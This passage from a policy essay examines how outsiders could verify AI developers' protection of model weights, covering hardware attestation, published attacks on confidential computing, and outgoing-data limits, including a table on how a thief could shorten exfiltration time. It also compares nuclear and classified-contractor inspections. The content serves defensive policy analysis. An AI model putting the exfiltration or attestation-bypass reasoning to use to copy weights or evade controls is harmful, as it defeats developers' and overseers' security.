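Few rules require a developer to let anyone do this work. Anthropic's own policy requires an external review only in limited circumstances, and the reviewers need expertise in testing models rather than in computer security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its proposal for national rules, goes further by requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Developers would also have to describe their security programme publicly "at a high level". An evaluator could comply by reviewing what the company wrote about its security, without examining the security itself.

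The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators of models, but according to Charnock and colleagues it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, from putting questions to a model to examining its internal workings. Even an evaluator with the deepest access might learn nothing about who can copy the model. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access for these tests could create more opportunities to steal the weights unless the company takes precautions.

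Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Compulsory audits would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a developer couldn't decide to stop having them. How much they improve weight security will depend on whether auditors test the defences or only check that the company follows its published framework. If a framework promises little about the weights, a developer with poor security could pass the second kind of audit.

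A yearly audit also misses changes between visits. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison badly misleading because bank supervisors are backed by state power.

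EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic started the following month with six METR employees, giving them company equipment and a place to work. The company can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

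Unlike a visiting auditor, security specialists with the same access could choose the day they ask for the list of people who can reach the weights, watch how staff respond to a real alarm, and notice when a new data centre receives a copy. They would also become insiders, whom a spy might try to bribe or impersonate, so their own names would belong on the access list if they could reach the weights. They shouldn't need access to the weights themselves, because they can inspect permissions and logs without being able to open the files.

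## Can hardware prove where the weights are and who can read them?

An evaluator working at a developer can inspect permissions and logs, but the developer and its cloud providers run the machines that produce them. Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a report that identifies the program. Even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to fake this report. Engineers call the technique confidential computing and the signed report a hardware attestation.

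Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the technique lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. A developer that trusts the chip's maker could therefore rent servers from a cloud provider without trusting the provider's staff with its weights.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs, a security firm, now calls itself Irregular.) The paper describes a system that decrypts the weights only inside the protected area:

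1. The developer encrypts the weights, stores the file on the provider's disks, and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures each piece of software as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short code that would almost certainly come out different if anyone had changed the software.
3. The protected program creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. The hardware puts the public one into a report with the measurement, and signs the report with a secret key that only genuine hardware should have.
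4. The key service checks the signature, and checks that the measurement matches a program the developer has approved.
5. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected program can open it, and sends it to the server.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

A technician at the data centre who copies the disk gets an encrypted file without the key. If the technician alters the program to also save the weights elsewhere, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key.

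### What an outside verifier would need

These checks normally reassure the developer about its cloud provider. Somebody checking the developer's own claim would need several things, from several organisations:

| What the verifier needs | From whom | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh signed report from each server that holds the weights | The developer or cloud provider | To see which program each server loaded |
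| Certificates for the chips, and a list of any that are no longer trustworthy | The chip maker | To check that the signature is genuine |
| The program's source code | The developer | To look for ways it could leak the weights |
| Instructions for building the program | The developer | To check that the measured program matches the source code |
| The key service's rules and logs | Whoever runs the service | To see who else could get the key |
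| A list of every copy of the weights | The developer and its partners | To find copies that this system doesn't protect |

The loader's source code should be fairly easy to share. It is general enough to run many models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting secrets in it because an attacker could extract them. Publishing it should do little harm, by Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything except its key is public.

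Somebody who had broken into the developer's build machines could add a leak that doesn't appear in the source code, so a verifier who only read the code would miss it. The best remedy is a build process that always produces the same program from the same source code. The verifier can then build the program independently and compare its measurement with the one in the chip's report.

The key service may be the easiest part of the system to overlook. The cloud provider's own service will be the most convenient for developers, but the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could also get the key by adding one rule. Even a well-run service can fail if it still approves an old version of the loader with a known flaw, because an attacker can run that version. RAND's two highest security levels avoid some of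 these problems by requiring the hardware to create and keep the key inside the protected area.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, mentions that other parties could validate the code and run independent key services. An independent key service would be far more useful to the public than one run by the developer, because an outside body could refuse to release a key to a program it hadn't examined and would have its own record of every release.

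### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose the verifier gets everything in the table except the list of copies, and every check passes for one server.

| Claim | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The server loaded the approved program | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| The chip is genuine | Yes, if nobody has stolen or extracted a signing key |
| Debugging features that could expose the weights are off | Yes, if the measurement covers those settings |
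| The approved program is safe | No, it may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed |
| No other copy of the weights exists | No, a copy elsewhere produces no report |
| The training clusters are equally secure | No, unless they use the same system and supply their own reports |
| The server is in a guarded building | No, the report identifies software, not a place |

Other copies almost certainly exist, because a developer normally trains a model outside any protected area and encrypts the weights afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. They suggest that for the most dangerous models, a developer could destroy the unencrypted originals, or train inside a protected area from the start so that even its own staff never had direct access to the weights. A verifier could check the reports from such a training run,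 but could not use hardware to confirm that a developer had deleted every unencrypted copy.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found the flaw and tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, none of which prevented the attack. The flaw affects the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. It may not affect every key service, but a verifier shouldn't treat a valid attestation report as evidence that a server is in a particular data centre.

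Chips might eventually be able to prove roughly where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes measuring how quickly a chip replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to sign its reply, and anyone who extracted its secret key could sign from somewhere else. Even if the location were correct, the verifier would still need attestation to know whether the chip held the weights.

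### Trusting the chip maker

This kind of verification requires trusting whoever makes the security hardware. A flaw in the chip, a stolen signing key or a hidden back door could produce a valid report for a server that was leaking weights. Some cloud providers build their own security hardware, as Amazon does with its Nitro system, so the verifier has to trust the same company that runs the servers. Amazon says its staff have no access to data on Nitro, and the security consultancy NCC Group has reviewed that claim.

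A verifier who is mainly worried about criminals can reasonably trust a large chip maker. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty has more reason to distrust a chip maker, especially one based in the rival's country.

#### Attacks on protected memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protection with cheap equipment and physical access to a server. KU Leuven announced an attack, Battering RAM, that used a device costing less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reported that another attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer memory and also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside them.

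A third attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. It requires a device costing under $200, brief access to the machine, and control of the server's software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), researchers could read protected memory on an up-to-date Intel system. They could also change the measurement that a program uses to prove it started in a trusted state, so an attacker-controlled program could pass as an approved one.

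Attackers can sometimes defeat attestation without physical access to the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how they could use software alone to extract the root secret behind it on an older generation of AMD chips.

The chip makers consider the physical attacks out of scope rather than failures of their products. Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research didn't change this position. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. This is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers, who can't attach a device to a server. But it leaves a gap for a developer that wants to protect its weights from its cloud provider. A provider already has what DDRop requires, since it controls much of the server's software and employs people who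 can open the machine.

Current hardware therefore can't settle the dispute over whether a cloud provider's staff could extract Claude's weights. It would make the theft harder, because a team would need special equipment and skill, and might leave traces. But an outsider who received a forged report over the internet couldn't tell it from a genuine one. RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for protected areas that also resist physical attack, so a developer relying on these products would also need guards, cameras and sealed cases, and somebody would have to check those in person.

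#### The December 2026 announcement

Attestation also depends on cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

It is unknown whether these weaknesses affect attestation. An attacker might be able to forge a chip's report without touching a server if they affect the signatures on those reports. If they affect the encryption of stored weights, an attacker who copied an encrypted file years ago might now be able to open it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed both dangers in 2025. Until the companies say more, a verifier could at least ask which algorithms each part of the system uses and how quickly the developer could replace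 them.

### How much speed it costs

Confidential computing slows a model because the server must encrypt data moving between its chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without confidential computing on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and changed nothing else.

| Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|
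| Answering questions, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Answering questions, with ordinary settings | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

A developer that needs 10,000 chips to serve its customers would need about 310 more if protected mode slowed them by 3%, and about 5,400 more if it slowed them by 35%. With good engineering, then, cost is no longer much of an excuse for leaving a finished model's weights unprotected. Training is harder to judge because the largest models train on many servers at once, and the study did not measure traffic between servers. Protected mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, which hinders researchers in a way the percentages don't include.

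Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their comparison is careful and they report the bad results along with the good ones. They did not test whether the protection works.

### How far developers have got

In 2025, Anthropic described its work on confidential computing as "still early". Not every AI chip fully supported the technique, so the company was building a system around a small trusted loader. The loader runs separately from the rest of the server software, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and signing requires review by several engineers.

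This design is sensible because engineers can change most of the server's software without endangering the weights, and an auditor has much less code to examine. But the auditor would also need to check the build system and the reviews, since a malicious program with a valid signature could still get through. Anthropic also said that for now it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates customers' programs from each other. The system as described would therefore protect the weights better against outside hackers than against the providers.

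Other companies use the technique mainly to protect users. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that keeps customers' questions and answers private even from whoever operates the machines. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027, and notes that the services could also protect weights. No leading developer appears to have published attestations covering every server that runs its best model.

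### Checking which weights produced an answer

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* a prototype for a different problem, checking that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on the company's live service. While building it, Anthropic also began signing all model output that moves between its internal systems, which has already revealed one rare, harmless error. The company first called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification" because it thinks formal proof is only one of several ways to get high assurance.

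Inference verification could catch an intruder who swaps Claude's weights for a version with a hidden flaw, or a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model under the same name. It could also help show that customers are using the same model that outside evaluators tested. But it would not detect a thief who copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, because every answer would still come from the right weights.

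The technique might help against a thief who disguises pieces of the weights as ordinary answers from the public service. If a separate, secure system compared those answers with what the model should have produced, it would reveal the disguised data. The check would need a tolerance, because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, and a patient thief could hide a little data within that tolerance. Anthropic has not said that it uses the prototype this way, and it has published no error rates.

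### Limits on outgoing data

If a developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy out a one-terabyte file. If the developer notices the theft within three days, the thief has at most about a quarter of the file.

A thief can shorten this time by compressing the file or using several connections at once:

| What the thief does | Time needed |
|---|---|
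| Takes the whole file over one connection | 11.6 days |
| Compresses it to half the size | 5.8 days |
| Takes a version a tenth of the size, which RAND advises assuming is useful | 28 hours |
| Takes the whole file over ten connections, each with its own limit | 28 hours |
| Takes the smaller version over ten connections | 2.8 hours |

The last problem is much worse for large services. A developer might run its model on 1,000 groups of chips, each with a full copy of the weights and its own limit of one megabyte per second. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different thousandth of the file from each and have all of it in about 17 minutes. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the combined rate, or an alarm that detects small increases across many groups at once.

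Low bandwidth limits are practical for running a model because text takes up little space. At about four bytes a token, one megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens every second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar limit to keep groups of chips from being combined for large training runs. The chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside, so they could run a model but not help train a large one with chips elsewhere. Training across several sites needs far more outside traffic, so a limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent this kind of training.

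#### How an outsider could check the limit

A verifier would check that the limit on outgoing data rates covers every connection out of the room where the weights are, including those for maintenance and backups. The verifier would then send out a decoy file over one connection and over many to measure the total rate. The verifier would also send it slowly enough to stay under the limit, to see how long the staff take to notice. If a theft would take 28 hours and the staff need two days to notice, the limit doesn't protect the weights.

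The verifier also needs to know who can raise the limit and how often they have done so. If the limit is only a software setting, an intruder with administrator rights might change it. A separate device that physically can't send data faster than the limit is safer and easier to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could verify such limits with physical access and monitoring, without seeing any of the developer's code. This helps when the developer doesn't trust the inspector.

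Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it hoped eventually to lower its limits on outgoing data until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even after compromising much of its network. It added that setting up the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect intruders. It has not published the limits. It has also considered putting a limit in the trusted loader. A chip's report could then be evidence for the limit too, because removing the limit would change the loader's measurement.

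The strictest limit is to allow no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that its staff could work on isolated networks within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Ideas from research on AI treaties

Researchers who study how rival states could verify an agreement about AI face a harder version of the same problem, because each side expects the other to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owner says they are and that there are no undeclared uses. Attestation helps with the first task, but finding a secret copy of the weights, which is an undeclared use, requires other methods.

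The study, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six largely independent ways of checking. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

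The separate devices have an important advantage over attestation because both sides can examine them before installation and neither has to rely on the chip maker. Engineers could also add some of them to existing chips. But nobody has thoroughly tested these devices yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the devices and the chips' own features until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the people responsible.

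These treaty proposals are also poorly suited to detecting stolen weights. They concern projects that use thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model. Someone who stole a finished model could run it on far fewer chips, and inspectors might never notice.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can't trust a chip's signed report could still visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

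## What can be learned from inspections of classified sites and nuclear material?

Hardware can't yet prove that a developer's weights are secure, so inspectors still have to visit the sites and test the defences. The US government already does this at private companies that hold classified information or nuclear material. Its inspectors have a right of entry, and it can stop a company with inadequate security from continuing the work. The long records of both systems give some idea of what similar inspections of AI developers could achieve.

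### How the government checks classified contractors

A company that wants to handle classified information first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it is eligible for access. It must then follow 32 CFR Part 117, a federal rule on matters such as who may see classified material, how staff are trained and which events the company must report. It also needs a programme for spotting insiders who might misuse their access.

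The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees an estimated 90–95% of US classified contracts. *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how DCSA inspectors review each company's security while computer specialists check the systems that process classified data. The inspectors rate the company from superior to unsatisfactory and set deadlines for fixing problems. If a company has serious weaknesses, DCSA can invalidate or revoke its clearance, which ends its classified work. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison.

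DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared sites. In fiscal year 2025, it had 479 staff and spent $163 million on this work, and it completed 4,634 reviews. It recorded 815 security violations, most of which the contractors had reported themselves. The most common was a "data spill", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. DCSA also listed 1,032 weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed.

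These totals are weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal from a contractor, because a company that reports every spill adds more to the count than one that notices none. Only about 11% of the open weaknesses concerned the security of information systems, compared with 22% for procedures and 20% for training. This may be because contractors have good systems, or because reviewers find gaps in paperwork more easily than gaps in networks.

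The best-documented failure is that DCSA doesn't visit often enough. Official guidance calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but in fiscal 2023 the agency completed about a third of the reviews that were due. At the 2025 pace, an average site would wait about 2.7 years for a review. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. In 2023 the agency proposed adding more than 400 field staff, but the Pentagon had not acted on the proposal by September 2025. DCSA is now doing more reviews remotely and testing a scheme to hand some of the work to the contractors.

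Even so, visits reveal problems that companies' own statements don't. Mitch and colleagues write that the Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own protection of sensitive unclassified information. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that contractors lacked basic measures such as multi-factor login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

An employee of a cleared company can still steal secrets. Edward Snowden was working for Booz Allen Hamilton, a cleared contractor, when he copied secret files from the NSA in 2013. He worked at a government site, so a review of his employer's offices would probably not have stopped him. Similarly, a review of an AI developer's offices would reveal little about security at a cloud provider's data centre.

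### Nuclear sites and the attacker they must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts by defining the attacking force that a site must be able to defeat, including its characteristics, equipment and tactics. This definition is called the "design basis threat". The regulations describe the force in general terms, and the details are secret. Power plants must prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent theft because they hold highly enriched uranium that could be used in weapons.

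Every three years, the NRC tests each site with mock assaults, which it calls force-on-force exercises. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how they worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a model of it.
2. With advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at possible weak points.
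3. A mock attacking force carries out the scenarios, using simulated weapons and explosives. One shift of guards takes part while another protects the real plant.
4. The NRC judges the defence, and the site has to correct any serious weakness.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises at 18 sites and judged the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some of the equipment they are after, but not enough to cause a disaster.

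The NRC publishes these totals and, according to its policy, the cover letters of security inspection reports, but it withholds the details of the findings. Congress gets a separate, non-public account. If a site has a serious problem, the NRC can fine the operator, suspend its licence or order a plant to shut down.

#### How much a passed test is worth

These tests have found serious weaknesses. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants under an earlier programme, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the plants knew the tests were coming and had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that performance has since improved significantly, with about 5–10% of plants failing each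 year.

Sites still know when a mock attack is coming, because inspectors plan it with them on the premises. A passed exercise therefore shows how guards perform when they are prepared, which is probably better than how they would perform on an ordinary night. The sample is also small. A site whose defences would fail against one in five of the attacks they are supposed to stop would still have a 64% chance of passing two exercises.

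The most persistent criticism is about who plays the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, has managed a mock attacking force since 2004, when it hired the company that guarded half the country's reactors to train and manage the team. That company would look better if the attackers lost, and a watchdog group called the arrangement "a blatant conflict of interest", according to OODA Loop (2004).

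The NRC has tried to limit the conflict. It sets standards for the attackers' training and requires their work to be separate from that of the plant's guards, according to an NRC background paper. When two plant owners, NextEra and Entergy, supplied a second team, NRC staff concluded that their oversight had dealt with the concern. In 2018 the NRC considered hiring an outside company or using a government team, but it kept the industry-run force. These precautions probably prevent attackers from losing on purpose, but a government team would have no reason to do so.

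#### The 2026 changes

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme that replaces eight of the agency's 11 security procedures (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also phase out the mock assaults it leads. The plants will then run their own while the NRC watches.

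*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff paper behind the decision, proposed letting plants write the attack scenarios, subject to NRC approval. It also proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective" because they encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. A separate change would cap how many of the defined attacker's abilities an exercise can use, under a scoring method the industry is developing.

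In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC defends the programme as keeping the same goals while using about half the resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. Lyman adds that the NRC's staff had not even offered the commissioners the option of merely watching the exercises, and considers that option legally dubious. The law says the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and reduce conflicts of interest.

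The staff are right that simulations and pauses can distort a result, and guards may learn more from an exercise that isn't graded. But if the NRC stops judging outcomes, the public will no longer be able to learn from its annual report how often the defence failed. That is the most useful figure the programme publishes, and AI developers currently publish no comparable figure about their weights.

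### Voluntary missions from abroad

The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a gentler kind of check. At a government's invitation, it sends a team of specialists from other countries to compare the host's rules, and usually the protection of one or more sites, with international guidance. The team gives the government a confidential report with recommendations. The host decides whether to publish any of it and whether to act on it. (The agency's better-known safeguards inspections do a different job, checking that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons.)

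A similar service for AI would not need a new regulator, and developers could learn from how others protect their weights. It would give the public only weak evidence, because only willing hosts take part and they can keep the results to themselves. Using foreign specialists would also be a bigger problem than it is for nuclear sites. Governments broadly share an interest in keeping each other's uranium away from terrorists, but they might want a rival's model weights for themselves. The US would probably hesitate to show foreign specialists how its leading developers protect their weights.

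### What these systems have that weight security lacks

| Feature | Classified contractors | Nuclear sites | AI developers' weights in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker fixed by law | No, the rules mostly list required measures | Yes | No, each developer chooses |
| Government inspectors with clearances | Yes | Yes | None with this job |
| Regular, realistic attacks | Not part of the ordinary review | Every three years | Only if the developer arranges them |
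| Power to stop the work | Yes, by revoking a clearance | Yes, by suspending a licence or ordering a shutdown | Mainly fines under state laws |
| Public results | National totals | National totals and limited information on each plant | Whatever the developer publishes |

Defining in law which attackers a developer must defend against would probably help most. Anthropic was able to exclude sophisticated insiders from its promise in May 2025 by editing a footnote, whereas a nuclear plant can't drop an attacker it finds too expensive to stop. Lawmakers could use one of RAND's five classes of attacker as the definition. They would also have to decide whether to include foreign states. US rules don't require nuclear plants to defend against attacks by an enemy government; they leave that to the US government. Copying this rule for model weights would leave out theft by foreign governments, which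 is one of the main dangers.

Inspectors with security clearances could use intelligence about those states that private auditors never see. Inspections need not take an excessive amount of time. By King's figures, a nuclear plant has been getting about 287 hours of security inspection a year, which the new programme will cut to between 149 and 170. METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic's research took several times as long. An inspectorate would also have only a handful of leading developers to cover, while DCSA has thousands of sites. Hiring people who understand both AI systems and state hackers would be harder.

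The power to suspend would need adapting for AI, because shutting down a reactor makes it less dangerous, while closing a developer's public service would leave the weights where they were. It would be more useful for an AI regulator to be able to order a developer to take the weights offline, remove them from a badly protected site or stop training a more dangerous model. If government agencies relied on the model, the regulator might face the kind of pressure that led FedRAMP to approve Microsoft's GCC High.

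### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft even after a plant's guards have failed to stop it. Fuel plants have to account for their uranium, so if someone steals a substantial amount, the measured stock should eventually fall short of the records. Counting a developer's weight files would not reveal a theft, because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals behind. In this respect, weights are more like classified documents, which spies can also copy without removing them.

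Guards and fences also matter less for weights, because most attackers would come over a network. The NRC's results suggest that cybersecurity is harder to get right. In 2025, 26 NRC cybersecurity inspections at power plants produced 41 findings, while the 259 other security inspections there produced 20. The NRC explains that its cybersecurity inspections are fairly new and expects fewer findings as plants gain experience. It plans to do them every three years instead of every two, though King acknowledges that this could delay the discovery of weaknesses.

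A nuclear plant's walls, gates and reactor stay where they are for decades, so a three-year-old exercise still provides some evidence about its current defences. In the same period, an AI developer may have moved its weights to several new data centres and replaced much of its software. It would need much more frequent tests, or permanent on-site inspectors like those at reactors.

Staff screening would also be difficult, because normally only US citizens can get a clearance under the rules for classified contractors, and AI developers employ many researchers from other countries. A developer that applied those rules to everyone who works with the weights might lose some of its best people, perhaps to foreign competitors. The nuclear industry's approach would fit better because it lets plants screen non-citizens for access. Nevo cites the NRC's rules as a precedent for screening AI staff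 and suggests that DCSA help design the process, but notes that such screening might require changes to employment law. DCSA also examines whether foreign owners could influence a contractor, which would matter for developers with large foreign investors.

### Who wants such a system for AI, and who objects

Mitch and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed plan. They studied seven American security systems, including those for classified contractors and nuclear plants, and proposed several ways to apply the lessons to AI. Under the strictest proposal, Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. A developer would register each model and assess its own security, and the regulator would assign the model to a risk tier based on how much computing power was used to train it. The developer would then submit a security plan, undergo inspections and attack tests, and report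 on its risks every quarter. The regulator could demand repairs, impose rising fines, name companies that failed to comply and suspend their operations.

Mitch and colleagues present this as an option rather than a recommendation, and think it makes most sense if AI could cause a catastrophe. They admit that they had too little public data to tell which of the seven systems produced the best security. The argument for copying the nuclear or classified system is therefore based more on the tools it uses than on proof that those tools work better than others.

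For the most sensitive models, Nevo would go further and have the government own extremely secure data centres. It would run them in partnership with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models. The aim is to have the option ready without forcing every developer to use it. Inspectors wouldn't need a cloud provider's permission to examine a government-owned site, but they would be checking their own government's work.

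The most common objection to strict security rules is the cost of complying with them. Mitch and colleagues report that such rules deter some small firms from defence work because the firms have no security staff to handle compliance. Strict rules for AI could similarly protect large developers from new competitors, and could slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A regulator could reduce the first problem by covering only the most capable models, whose developers can usually afford security staff. The second problem is harder to address, although rivals can also catch up by stealing poorly protected weights.

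Security rules could also reduce openness. A rule requiring developers to guard the weights of every model above a certain size would in effect forbid anyone from publishing such a model. Supporters of open models would see this as a ban disguised as a security rule. Lawmakers could exempt published weights, but a developer might then escape inspection by announcing that it planned to publish. Secrecy could also spread from the defences to research, because researchers who need clearances and permission to travel may publish less, including about safety.

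The objection about state control has become stronger in 2026. An official who can suspend a developer for poor security could threaten to do so for other reasons, and developers have already had disputes with the government over military use of their models. The NRC's recent history shows that a government could also weaken a strict inspectorate after creating it, whether to help the industry or to please the president. In a May 2025 executive order, the president told the NRC to reform itself, and within a year its commissioners had voted to stop running the mock assaults.

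Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and speed. They want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, with standards that the government approves. This would make it harder for one official to shut a developer down or stop the audits. But private auditors can't compel a developer to admit them unless a law or contract requires it, and they don't have access to the intelligence that cleared inspectors do. A law could require tests like those that banks undergo, with officials defining the attacker, and give the private testers the right to publish the result.
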